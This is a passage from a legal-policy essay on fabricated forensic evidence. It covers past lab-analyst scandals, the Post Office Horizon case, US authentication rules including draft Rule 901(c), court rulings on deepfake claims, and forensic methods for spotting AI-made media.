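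The clue in Dookhan's case was an impossible workload. She reported testing more than 500 samples a month, while most chemists at Hinton tested perhaps 50 to 150. Colleagues remarked that they seldom saw her at a microscope, and a supervisor who checked her work in 2010 reviewed the paperwork but retested no samples. In June 2011 she took 90 samples from the evidence store without signing for them, then forged a colleague's initials in the log. She stopped testing but stayed at the laboratory until March 2012. The full story emerged that summer, after the State Police took over the laboratory and questioned her.

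Woods handled two to three times as many cases as other analysts and received awards and high performance ratings for nearly 30 years, Bradbury reports in *Inside the investigation of a Colorado Bureau of Investigation scientist*. In 2014 a colleague raised doubts about her testing with a technical leader, according to The Colorado Sun. In 2018 a reviewer compared data taken directly from the instrument with Woods's worksheet and found that values were missing. According to a note from the time, Woods had noticed the problem and deleted the values because she did not want to redo the work.

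That should have been enough to reopen her old cases. Instead, managers took her off casework, and Colorado Politics' *State crime lab debacle had earlier warnings of misconduct* (2024) reports that they made her seek professional counselling. She was back on active cases in November 2018. The quality manager finished reviewing the incident in 2021, after a supervisor confirmed that nothing similar had happened since. A former official who was supposed to have been briefed told Hassenstab that he could not remember it.

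An intern finally exposed Woods in September 2023, while collecting old data to study how useful certain swabs were in sexual assault cases. In a 2018 case, she noticed a cycle threshold for male DNA with no quantity beside it. The cycle threshold is the number of copying rounds needed before the instrument detects DNA. The instrument uses it to calculate the quantity, so neither value should appear alone, and someone must have edited the spreadsheet by hand. The bureau found more than 30 such cases within two weeks and 652 affected cases by January 2024. Tabachnik's *Colorado Bureau of Investigation identifies problems with more than 1,000 cases* reports that the total had reached 1,003 by the end of the bureau's review.

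Farak's colleagues caught her quickly once she became careless. In January 2013 one of them could not find some samples, a supervisor searched Farak's bench, and police arrested her within days. By then she had been taking the laboratory's drugs for about eight years.

In all four cases someone in the laboratory noticed something wrong, but outsiders or chance usually forced the institution to act. These are also only the cases that came to light, and all four analysts repeated the misconduct for years. An analyst who invented one result in one important case would not have an impossible workload or a visible pattern in her files. The known scandals are probably poor evidence of how often that happens.

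### What happened to the analysts

Three of the four went to prison, but Zain did not. A West Virginia jury acquitted him of perjury in 1995, and he avoided a perjury trial in Texas in 1997 because the time limit for prosecution had passed. Prosecutors then tried him for fraud, on the theory that he had accepted his salary while failing to do his job (The Daily Utah Chronicle, *Chemist charged with felony fraud*, 2001). The jury could not agree, and he died before a second trial.

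Dookhan pleaded guilty in November 2013 and Farak in January 2014. Woods pleaded guilty on 23 June 2026 to perjury, forgery, committing a cybercrime and attempting to influence a public servant. Prosecutors dropped dozens of other counts, according to ABC News' *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal* (2026). On 8 September a judge in Golden, Colorado, sentenced her to ten years in prison, with the three other sentences running at the same time, according to CBS News' *Former Colorado DNA analyst guilty of manipulating data sentenced to prison* (2026).

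Woods's sentence is by far the longest, but the legal consequences of her misconduct continue. ABC News' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026) reports that Michael Clark, whose murder conviction was overturned in court, left prison in 2025 and faces a retrial. A dishonest analyst can also help guilty defendants. In two homicide cases, prosecutors accepted plea deals with lighter sentences because they feared that Woods's involvement would lead to acquittals. Other convicted people are still challenging their convictions, and the state expects to spend more than $11 million on its response.

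### Undoing thousands of convictions at once

West Virginia's court ruled that any evidence Zain had ever offered was unreliable as a matter of law, so nobody had to prove again that he had lied. Each prisoner seeking relief still had to file a petition and agree to a DNA test paid for by the state. A judge would then decide whether the remaining evidence was sufficient to support the verdict. Relief was harder to get for prisoners who had pleaded guilty, who generally had to show that they knew of Zain's results when they entered the plea.

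In 2006, after a further investigation, the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia declined to apply the same automatic rule to the laboratory's other serologists. It did create a special procedure for prisoners convicted on serology evidence between 1979 and 1999, and it suggested moving the laboratory to an independent agency, according to the West Virginia Record's *Court asks officials to consider taking crime lab from State Police*.

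This approach did not work for Dookhan's cases. Most were drug convictions obtained through guilty pleas, and many of the defendants had served their sentences, no longer had a lawyer and did not know that a chemist had lied. In *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District*, several of them asked the state's highest court to deal with all the cases together. Prosecutors had by then produced lists of more than 20,000 defendants, according to Justia's *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District*.

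In January 2017 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2017) refused what the defendants called a global remedy. They had proposed either cancelling all the convictions and barring new prosecutions, or giving prosecutors a year to retry whichever cases they chose. The court considered a permanent bar a last resort, and it wanted a judge to consider each case that remained in dispute. It did accept that ordinary procedure had become too slow, so it ordered a process with three phases:

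1. Prosecutors went through their lists and moved to dismiss every case they could not, or would not, prosecute again.
2. The remaining defendants received a clear notice explaining what Dookhan had done and what they could do about it.
3. The state's public defender agency provided lawyers for those who could not afford one and wanted to seek a new trial.

The first phase resolved most of the cases because prosecutors, who could previously keep a conviction by doing nothing, now had to act to keep it. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *First Report of the Special Master* (2017) records that prosecutors in seven districts had to file their decisions on which cases to keep by 18 April 2017. For every case they kept, they also had to certify that they could prove what the drug was without relying on Dookhan. They gave up more than 21,000 cases and kept a few hundred.

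The result was close to what the defendants had asked for, and it's fair to ask why it took nearly five years. Justice Geraldine Hines, who dissented, would have cancelled all the convictions. The argument against this is that most of the powders probably were illegal drugs, since police seldom send anything else to a drug laboratory, so doing so would have cleared many guilty people. But nobody could tell which defendants were guilty, and the state had caused that uncertainty. The court's compromise seems reasonable for minor drug offences, which prosecutors could drop. It would work much less well for murders and rapes, as Colorado is discovering.

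### The prosecutors in the Farak case

As far as anyone has established, Dookhan acted alone, although her managers ignored obvious signs of misconduct. After Farak's arrest, lawyers committed a second wrong.

When police searched Farak's car in January 2013, they found worksheets from her addiction treatment on which she had written about using drugs at work. Some clearly dated from 2011. The state attorney general's office, which was prosecuting her, nevertheless let judges and defence lawyers believe that she had begun tampering with samples only months before her arrest. This mattered to prisoners because a later start date put fewer convictions in doubt. Defence lawyers asked to see everything police had seized, and the office resisted. One of the lawyers, Luke Ryan, inspected the seized material in autumn 2014 and found the worksheets.

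In 2017 Judge Richard Carey found that two assistant attorneys general had committed misconduct between 19 January 2013 and 1 November 2014 by withholding evidence that could help defendants. Massachusetts district attorneys' *Response of District Attorneys* (2017) accepts that people whose samples Farak had tested deserved notice and relief, and proposes *Bridgeman* as the model. The attorney general suggested also including people whose samples other chemists at Amherst had tested from June 2012 onwards. In 2018 the Massachusetts court went further than either proposal, citing the prosecutors' misconduct as one reason. It dismissed Farak's own cases, every methamphetamine case from her time at Amherst and every case tested there after the start of 2009. In 2023 it disbarred one of the two lawyers, Anne Kaczmarek.

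Farak's lie ended with her arrest, but the lawyers prolonged its consequences for another 21 months. They did this without inventing anything, so a rule against fabrication would not have applied to them. West Virginia's court had already held, in the Zain case, that the state must answer for false evidence whether or not the prosecutor knew it was false. That ruling does not help a prisoner who never learns that there are grounds for a complaint.

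### The Post Office and the presumption about computers

In 1999 the Post Office, a company owned by the British state, began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for losses. When Horizon showed a shortfall they could not explain, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, including cases brought by other bodies. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison while pregnant in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000.

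Nobody has shown that the Post Office invented the shortfalls. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause them, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. At first the Horizon evidence was unreliable rather than fabricated, because the people offering it could sincerely have believed the computer. Their sincerity became harder to argue after July 2013, when a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known of bugs and had not told the courts. The Post Office stopped using the witness but did not give Clarke's advice to the people already convicted. From then on its conduct looks much like that of the Farak prosecutors.

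Journalism did more to expose the Post Office case than the laboratory scandals. The trade magazine Computer Weekly published seven subpostmasters' complaints in 2009, and a civil claim by more than 500 of them eventually forced the disclosure of the technical evidence. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in May 2024. The statute excluded cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports slow progress in reviewing about 100 of those cases.

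English evidence law made the convictions easier to obtain. From 1984, a prosecutor using a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law. The commission thought the rule had become a burden and that most computer errors would either be obvious or come from bad data entry. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was some evidence that it was not.

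This is sensible for a speed camera or a shop till, since calling a software engineer in every trial would be impractical. But defendants may not have access to the evidence that would contradict the computer. A subpostmaster could say that she had not taken the money, but the error logs that might support her belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office, and a court could treat her request for them as a fishing expedition.

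The presumption still appears to be the law in late 2026. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice consulted on changing it, but no statute altering it seems to have come into force since. A public inquiry has separately made recommendations about the scandal, which the Cabinet Office tracks in *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), last updated in October. The ministry's proposals concentrated on evidence that software generates, as Horizon did, and would have excluded ordinary digital material such as text messages, photographs and video. The exclusion is understandable because police handle enormous amounts of such material, but a reform on those lines would probably do nothing in the recording case, where the clip would arrive as ordinary body-camera footage.

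The presumption also concerns computer faults, and a forger's computer works correctly. If an officer files a generated clip, the defence can argue that a person lied without having to rebut the presumption. The case would still resemble Horizon in practice, because the defendant knows that the evidence is wrong but the state holds nearly everything that could prove it.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

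Woodall went free because the state still had the biological evidence. Judge Holliday ordered officials to preserve evidence in 134 of Zain's cases so that it could be retested. In the laboratory case, a defence expert could test the swab from the knife if the police had kept some of it. Retesting drugs is less reliable if the analyst has handled the sample. NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, urged the Massachusetts court to bar new prosecutions partly because Dookhan might have corrupted the drugs. If she had, a laboratory could repeat the test correctly and still get the same false answer.

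A lawyer can do something similar to a retest of the statement by asking the shopkeeper about the scar. She may clearly remember that she never mentioned one, or she may have read the statement so many times that she now believes it.

Unlike a laboratory result, a generated clip of the suspect raising a knife has no underlying sample to retest. Unless the camera's original or someone else's footage survives, investigators can examine only the file.

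Zain and Woods each falsified a later record and left an earlier one intact, another weakness that AI could remove. Zain's worksheets disagreed with his data sheets, and Woods's spreadsheets disagreed with the instrument's data. A generative model could write an instrument file to match the report, so an expert comparing them would find no conflict. But DNA instruments usually process samples from several cases together, and investigators used the files of other cases in the same batch to recover some of the values Woods had deleted. A forger would therefore have to make the fake file agree with records that other people hold, or invent a whole run and explain why the laboratory used no chemicals for it.

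Fabrication with AI may also leave records that the older methods did not. Dookhan left no record of her thinking when she looked at a powder and wrote "cocaine", whereas the officer's instructions in *Gibson* survived. Such records can be useful. In Colorado, the case management software kept successive versions of Woods's workbooks, so investigators could see that someone had typed "Undetermined" over a number from the instrument.

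But the same laboratory lost much of its best evidence because it did not back up all of its instrument data and staff had been told to delete files during quarterly maintenance. Investigators therefore could not make a full comparison for work after August 2019. The manufacturer does not appear to have recommended the deletions. The bureau's accreditors had renewed its accreditation only five months before the intern's discovery. A log of AI use would be just as vulnerable if nobody decided in advance how long to keep it.

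Massachusetts prosecutors had Farak's worksheets in their files for nearly two years. A chatbot log held by a police force could stay hidden in the same way unless someone outside the force knows it exists and has the right to ask for it.

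## How courts decide whether an item is authentic, and who must prove a fake

An American prosecutor who wants a jury to see a video, a document or a laboratory file must first authenticate it. In federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the ordinary test, and Rule 902 lists items that can be authenticated without a witness. Most states have similar rules. The prosecutor is the "proponent" of the item, and the accused who objects to it is the "opponent". The test is so easy to pass that in practice the opponent usually has to persuade the jury that the item is fake. Since 2023 a committee of federal judges and lawyers has been considering whether to change this approach because of AI.

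### How an officer authenticates a body-camera clip

Rule 901(a) applies the "sufficient to support a finding" test, the same low standard as in *Huddleston*. Rule 901(b) gives ten examples of evidence that meets this standard, including a listener's recognition of a voice, the distinctive features of a document and, most simply, the testimony of a witness who knows what the item is.

To introduce footage of the shop robbery, the prosecutor would call Officer Reed and ask whether Reed was wearing a camera that evening, has watched the clip and considers it a fair and accurate record. If Reed answers yes to all three, the jury can see the clip. Nobody has to produce the camera, the upload record or the hash value. Defence counsel can suggest in cross-examination that Reed is lying, but the jury decides whether to believe Reed, and it will already have seen the clip.

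Many American courts also presume that officials handled an exhibit properly unless the opponent produces some evidence of tampering, a presumption they do not extend to private parties. They usually leave a gap in the chain of custody for the jury to weigh and seldom exclude the item because of it. This is understandable, since police stores handle huge numbers of exhibits and clerks do forget to sign for them. But it leaves the accused looking for evidence of tampering in records that the police keep.

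An honest officer can authenticate a fake too. Suppose a colleague generated the four seconds in which the suspect raises the knife. Reed remembers a dark shop and a lot of shouting, and after watching the clip twice before trial may sincerely remember the knife as well. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises an article by three scholars at Florida State University, who argue that the rules rest on an unstated premise that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. Volunteers did little better than guessing when judging AI-made clips, which is some evidence against that premise.

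### Systems and certificates

When no witness saw what a camera recorded, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the proponent authenticate the footage by describing the process or system behind it and showing that this process or system produces an accurate result. For example, a shop's security manager could authenticate footage of the empty shop at night by explaining how the camera works and how it stores its files.

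In theory, this test is stricter than asking Reed, because someone has to show that the system is accurate. Lawyers rarely choose it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, covers federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 and finds only nineteen that discuss authentication under the rule. Seven were criminal cases. The courts treated the evidence as admissible, or potentially so, in twelve cases and as inadmissible in the other seven. The proponent had relied on the rule in only two cases. Thirteen opinions mentioned a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate the item, and in several the court accepted such a witness as enough even though the opponent had argued for the stricter method.

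The pattern in these nineteen written opinions is discouraging for an accused who suspects a fake, though the sample is small and most authentication rulings take a few seconds and leave no opinion. The defense lawyer can argue that the prosecution should have to prove that the camera system is accurate, and the judge can answer that Officer Reed's testimony is enough.

Under Rule 902, some items can be authenticated without a witness. Since 2017 a qualified person has been able to certify in writing that an electronic system produced a record accurately (Rule 902(13)), or that a copy matches the original data, normally by comparing hash values (Rule 902(14)). The proponent must give written notice and let the other side inspect the record and the certificate before trial. For the robbery footage, a records clerk could truthfully certify that the file in court is identical to the one on the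 force's server, even if somebody had put a generated file on the server.

Some judges require more from a certificate. The essay describes a case in the Eastern District of New York in which the government wanted a general ruling admitting spreadsheets of encrypted messages. The judge refused because the certificate did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. Those are the right things to ask about a police file, though the government could presumably try again with a better witness.

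The opponent can also use two other federal rules. Rule 1003 normally lets a copy stand in for an original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Under either rule, the accused needs more than suspicion.

English courts reach a similar result with looser rules. In *R v Robson and Harris* (1972), the trial judge looked for a prima facie case that tape recordings were original, including evidence of their history up to their production in court, and left the final decision to the jury. Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 also lets a judge exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial too unfair. Defendants in the Crown Court normally have to file a defence statement before trial, so a claim that the police faked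 a recording should come out early.

### What courts have done with claims of AI fakery

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to those rules, collects such rulings. Its minutes for 7 May 2026, attached to its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), describe three rulings that disagree about who has to prove what.

In a case in the Eastern District of Virginia, the party opposing a video made a case that it was a deepfake, which the Committee's drafter considered credible. The court admitted the video anyway because a witness's testimony was enough. In a second case, a man accused of sexual assault said that a video of him committing it was a deepfake, and the court held that his claim affected the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility. Both results follow from Rule 901(a). If a witness vouches for a video, the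 court admits it even when the opponent has good evidence against it, because a reasonable jury could still believe the witness.

A New York appellate court reached the opposite result and excluded a video as a deepfake, finding that the proponent had not sufficiently authenticated it. A dissenting judge objected that the majority was making proponents prove in every case that a video is not a deepfake. The drafter told the Committee that its proposed rule would have changed both this result and the Virginia one, which suggests that the challenger in New York had offered little evidence of fakery.

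In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, filed a video of a supposed witness whose voice was flat and whose face twitched and repeated its expressions. In September 2025, Judge Victoria Kolakowski herself identified the video as a deepfake and dismissed the whole case as a sanction. The other side needed to show very little because the fake was so bad. Someone facing a clip that the best current model generated from real police footage can't count on the fake being so obvious.

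The ruling closest to the recording case is *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected the accused's claims that police had manipulated their body-camera footage because he had nothing to support them. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that new guidance for Canadian judges cites the decision with approval. Under the guidance, judges should neither accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration. The court was probably right about Medow, but an innocent man framed by police with a competent fake might have had just as little evidence to support his claim.

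A confidential informant gave federal authorities in Texas fabricated audiovisual material, and a grand jury indicted a person because of it. The government later dropped the case without explaining why on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that generative AI made the material, and that nothing public suggests a forensic examination caught it. The informant deceived the government, so this was not state fabrication as far as anyone knows, but it shows that prosecutors can obtain an indictment with a fake recording before any court has ruled on its authenticity.

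### Draft Rule 901(c)

The Committee has written a new rule for such disputes but has not approved it. Draft Rule 901(c) applies when a party objects that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, and it has two steps:

1. The opponent must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item. Simply calling it a deepfake is not enough.
2. If the opponent does so, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

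Suppose the accused in the robbery case finds a neighbour's doorbell video that shows him empty-handed at the moment when the police clip shows him with a knife. That would probably satisfy the first step. Reed's testimony would still be enough to put the police clip before the jury under the present rule, but ordinarily not under the draft, because the Committee's proposed note treats a witness with knowledge as insufficient once there is a real sign of fakery. The prosecution would need more, perhaps the camera's original file or footage from a second officer. If the judge then thought the clip 60% likely to be genuine, the jury would see it, and the defence could still argue that it was fake. If the judge thought it only 45% likely, the jury would not see it, though it might well be admitted under the present rule.

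The draft covers text and documents as well as recordings, including items that Rule 902 would admit on a certificate. The opponent must give reasonable notice before trial unless the court excuses them. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the Committee, predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants because judges are reluctant to make the defence reveal its strategy.

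Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, started the Committee's discussion of Rule 901(c) with a different draft, which it considered in April 2024. That draft required a challenger to show that an electronic item was more likely than not fabricated or altered, which is hard without access to the source. They later lowered the standard, so that the challenger need only show enough for a jury to reasonably find fabrication or alteration. The proponent must then show that the item's value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) also discusses how far judges could address the problem by applying the existing rules flexibly.

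The weakness of this proposal is its balancing test. A clip of the suspect with a knife is powerful proof only if it is genuine, so a judge cannot weigh its value without first deciding whether it is. The Committee's draft addresses that question directly, which seems better.

Rebecca Delfino, a law professor in Los Angeles, has argued since 2023 that the judge alone should decide whether audiovisual evidence is authentic, and should instruct the jury to accept that decision. This would stop lawyers from suggesting without any basis that a genuine video is a deepfake. But if a police forgery fooled the judge, the accused could no longer ask the jury to doubt it. In a submission to the Committee, Delfino (2025) warned that established methods such as checking metadata may not reveal AI manipulation, which makes it risky to rely on any one person's decision.

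### Why the Committee is waiting

In May 2025 the Committee decided not to publish draft Rule 901(c) for comment but to keep it ready in case problems arose, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. A year later it put off the decision again, mainly because few courts seemed to have encountered the problem.

The best evidence on deepfake challenges in court is a survey that the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, sent to all federal trial judges in January 2026. Of those judges, 931 (45%) responded. Fifteen said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, most of them just once. Among judges who had seen no such challenge, 82% said they would want some initial showing before considering one, and a narrow majority favoured amending the rules.

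The survey is decent evidence that federal litigants seldom raise the issue, but much weaker evidence of how many fakes there are, because judges could report only challenges that someone made. The question also left out written statements and laboratory data, so the results would not include a chatbot-written witness statement even if a defendant had objected to it. The survey did not cover state courts, which handle most American criminal cases.

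Members gave other reasons in May. One said that trial judges have long experience with forgeries under the existing rules, and that litigants have always been able to call experts on a disputed signature. Another noted that offering a deepfake in court is already a crime. She also supposed that a defendant might try to pass off a deepfake as genuine, but that the government generally would not. The minutes record no disagreement on that point. But four months later, in *Gibson*, an English court found that a police officer had used a chatbot to shape evidence for the prosecution. The Justice Department argued that the present rules are adequate and that a new one would encourage claims of fakery, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely.

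Furman leaned towards publishing the draft for comment. He thought AI fakes differ from older forgeries because they are very easy to make and very hard to detect, and because a recording of a defendant doing something has an outsized effect on a jury. The Federal Public Defender on the Committee agreed that courts should get ahead of the problem. Grimm had earlier agreed, in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, that the judiciary should move carefully, but he thought some change was necessary. There had always been fake evidence, he said, "but never fake evidence that so many people could produce so convincingly."

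Rulemaking is slow, which strengthens the case for starting early. Even if the Committee had published the draft in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028, and another year's delay presumably pushes that to December 2029. But a rule written too early could define generative AI in terms that are obsolete before any court applies them, and Furman records that members struggled with the definition.

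The Committee met again in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Brinsa reports no decision from the meeting, and the Committee does not appear to have voted to publish the draft. Afterwards, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project on AI evidence rules. As of early December 2026, Rule 901 is unchanged and draft Rule 901(c) has no legal force.

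### Could an innocent defendant pass the first step?

The draft may be a good answer to private fakes and still fail against the state. The argument for this runs as follows.

1. The accused has to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item.
2. He cannot get that evidence by looking at or listening to a good fake, and detection software may not be dependable enough to supply it.
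3. It must therefore come from the item's history, such as the device, the original file and the logs, or from outside facts that contradict it.
4. In a criminal case the police or the laboratory hold nearly all of that history, and if they made the fake they can also withhold or falsify the records.
5. Many defendants cannot afford an expert to study the material that they do receive.
6. So an innocent defendant will usually fail the first step. The judge will then apply the ordinary test, under which the officer's word is enough.

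The Committee has recognized part of this problem. Shapiro asked how an opponent could make the first showing if AI fakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the Committee as its Reporter, acknowledged the difficulty but said there would be other signs, such as the device a file came from or its place among genuine items.

In a memo dated 15 September 2026, Capra listed eight kinds of fact that might be enough. Brinsa observes that at most two of them concern what a person can see or hear in the item: glitches in sound or synchronisation, and unexplained edits or compression marks. For a police clip, the state would hold most of the others. Missing metadata, inconsistent time stamps and the absence of the original file all depend on what the force hands over. The force also keeps the chain-of-custody record, where a gap might show an opportunity for tampering,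 and knows whether its officers used AI tools. The only kind of fact the accused can look for entirely on his own is independent evidence that contradicts the item.

Independent evidence exists in many cases, because phones record their owners' movements, shops have cameras and passers-by film arrests. But it is least likely to exist where a careful fabricator would choose to use a fake, such as in a stairwell at night with no other witnesses.

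Furman gave the best reply to the argument. He suggested that a defendant might pass the first step fairly easily by swearing that he was not the person in the government's video. A defendant knows whether he did what the video shows, and his sworn account is evidence. Capra was more guarded, saying that the judge would have to find such evidence sufficient and that a simple claim of fakery would not shift the burden.

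How much the draft helps an innocent defendant depends largely on which of them is right. If a sworn denial is enough, the state would have to prove the authenticity of any clip that a defendant was willing to swear was false. If it is not, a defendant with no other evidence could not use the draft to challenge a clip. Swearing a denial is also risky. Federal Rule 104(d) protects an accused who testifies on a preliminary question from cross-examination on the other issues in the case, but his lawyer would still worry about giving prosecutors a sworn statement to compare with anything he says later.

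The Justice Department's worry about easy challenges is serious because of the liar's dividend, the advantage a guilty person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. At Guy Reffitt's trial for joining the attack on the US Capitol, his lawyer raised the possibility of deepfakes, and the jury convicted Reffitt in 2022. In a 2023 case over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recorded remarks by Elon Musk were genuine, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge found the argument deeply troubling and was inclined to make Musk testify about the remarks.

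Courts already have some protection against unfounded claims that evidence is fake. The Committee's proposed note relies on *United States v. Peterson*, in which a federal appeals court approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defendant had not connected it to his own case. It also cites *Lee v. City of Troy*, in which a court set aside a verdict because defence counsel had told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured. These rulings would also apply to an innocent defendant who was right that the evidence was fake but could not prove it.

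The other objection is that if every defendant could make prosecutors call an expert for every clip, trials would stop repeatedly and prosecutors would lose good evidence when they had no expert. At Kyle Rittenhouse's murder trial in Wisconsin in 2021, the prosecutor wanted to zoom in on a video on an iPad. The defence suggested that Apple's software used artificial intelligence to add detail, and the judge told the prosecution to produce an expert after a short break. It did not, so the jury watched the video without the zoom.

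Authenticating genuine police footage should usually cost little, though. A force that uses body cameras already has the original upload, a log of who opened it and often a second officer's recording, and it could produce these without hiring anyone. Authentication is harder for a private person who has lost the phone they filmed on. Only fifteen of the 931 judges in the survey reported any challenge, which is also some reason to doubt that there will be as many false claims as the Department fears. The number might grow if challenges became easier, but so far the liar's dividend has been about as rare in federal courts as the discovery of fakes.

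Another reply is that a judge can order the state to hand over what the accused needs. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16 lets the defence inspect items that the government will use at trial or that are material to preparing the defence, and under Rule 17 the defence can subpoena a company that runs the police force's video server. Public funds can pay for a defence expert in federal cases if the lawyer shows that one is necessary, and English legal aid can do the same.

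A defendant may need the logs to justify his request for them. Courts generally require him to explain why a request is more than speculative, as the subpostmasters found when they requested Horizon's error records. A disclosure order also works only if the agency obeys it honestly. Luke Ryan needed more than a year to see the worksheets that exposed Farak, even though nobody in that case had forged a document.

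The draft would be better with a modest change that lets the judge treat the state's failure to produce the original file and its access log as enough to satisfy the first step. This would apply where the state made the recording and controls its source. Capra's list already counts the absence of an original file in the accused's favour. A member of the Committee objected in May that even the present draft would make the burdens on prosecution and defence unequal. But the two sides already have unequal access to the evidence, since a defendant cannot produce a log from a server he has never had access to.

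### The three cases under these rules

These rules mostly do not cover the statement case. Officer Reed's chatbot invented a scar, but the shopkeeper signed the statement, so it is authentic in the ordinary sense that it is the one she signed. A lawyer could argue under the draft that generative AI fabricated the part about the scar. The prosecution could answer that it claims only that this is her signed statement, and a judge might well agree.

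In an American trial the shopkeeper would normally have to testify in person, since her written statement is hearsay. If she says she never saw a scar, the prosecutor can confront her with the statement she signed. Until now, federal jurors could generally use such a statement only as a reason to doubt her testimony, unless she had made it under oath in an earlier proceeding. An amendment to Rule 801 was due to take effect on 1 December 2026 unless Congress intervened. It removes the oath requirement, so jurors can treat the earlier statement as proof of the scar. English juries have been able to do this since 2005. The change makes sense for honest statements, because witnesses sometimes retract the truth under pressure. But it also makes a fabricated sentence in a police-written statement more useful to whoever added it.

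Rule 901 would not have applied to an American version of *Gibson* either, because the federal evidence rules, apart from those on privilege, do not govern sentencing hearings.

In the recording case, Reed's testimony or a clerk's certificate would be enough to put the generated four seconds before the jury. Draft Rule 901(c) would help the accused if he had the neighbour's video or if a judge accepted his sworn denial. The prosecution would then have to persuade the judge with stronger evidence than testimony. That would be hard if one person had forged the recording alone, but the prosecution could still succeed if a unit had also altered the original file and the log.

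The laboratory case shows a gap in the draft. The analyst can authenticate her data file by testifying that it came from her instrument, although separate rules on expert evidence would also apply to her conclusions. If a defence laboratory then tests what is left of the swab and finds no trace of the accused's DNA, that is strong evidence that her result was false, but it does not show that generative AI produced it. She might have typed the numbers by hand, as Zain or Dookhan could have done, or swapped the samples. Read literally, the draft would keep the low standard because the accused had proved fraud without proving which tool the analyst used.

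Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee that supervises the drafters, asked in May why the higher standard should apply only to fakes made with generative AI, and Furman wondered about covering every claim of fakery. Capra had reservations, partly because a wider rule would unsettle the law on authenticating social media posts. For evidence that a state laboratory produces, the wider rule looks clearly better, since a false DNA profile harms the accused equally whether a model or a person wrote it.

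## Whether forensic examination can identify AI-made evidence

A defendant who says that police footage is fake will often have only his own word to offer the judge, but a forensic examiner might find better evidence. She can run the file through an automated detector, a program trained on large collections of real and AI-made files to score new files for signs of AI. She can also investigate where the file came from by examining its structure, the camera or phone that supposedly made it, and the records around it. Detectors are quick and cheap but make many mistakes on realistic material. Examining the source reveals much more but requires access to things that the state holds.

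### What each method needs

A detector needs only the file. Some detectors look for faint noise that generators leave in the pixels, some look for unnatural changes from one frame to the next, and some use AI models that can describe a scene and point out what is wrong with it. The result is usually a number, such as an 86% likelihood that a video is fake. Pochron said at a 2025 symposium on deepfakes that every tool on the market was a black box in how it reached its percentage, Axios reported. A video might score 86% because a model generated it or because somebody compressed it heavily, and an examiner cannot tell which from the number alone. The rules for expert evidence determine whether a jury may hear the number.

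Source examination tests whether the file came from where the force says it did. Cameras and editing programs arrange the blocks of data inside a video file in characteristic ways, so an examiner can compare the suspect file with others from the same camera model. She can also look for the faint, fixed pattern that a sensor leaves in everything it records because manufacturing differences make some pixels slightly more sensitive than others. To find it she needs the camera, or plenty of footage known to have come from it, and heavy compression weakens the pattern. She then checks file numbers, time stamps and logs against the recordings made just before and after.

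The agenda papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reprint an article by Lars Daniel, who has examined digital evidence for more than sixteen years. In his experience, when an image's authenticity is seriously disputed, only an examination of the source device consistently gives a reliable basis for calling it genuine. A real photograph sits on a phone among thousands of others, with matching records of when it arrived and which app created it. If a screenshot shows a threatening message that appears nowhere in the phone's message database, notifications or backups, the message is probably fake. Daniel's view comes from casework, and examiners sell this service. Source examination seems to have no published error rate comparable to those for detectors.

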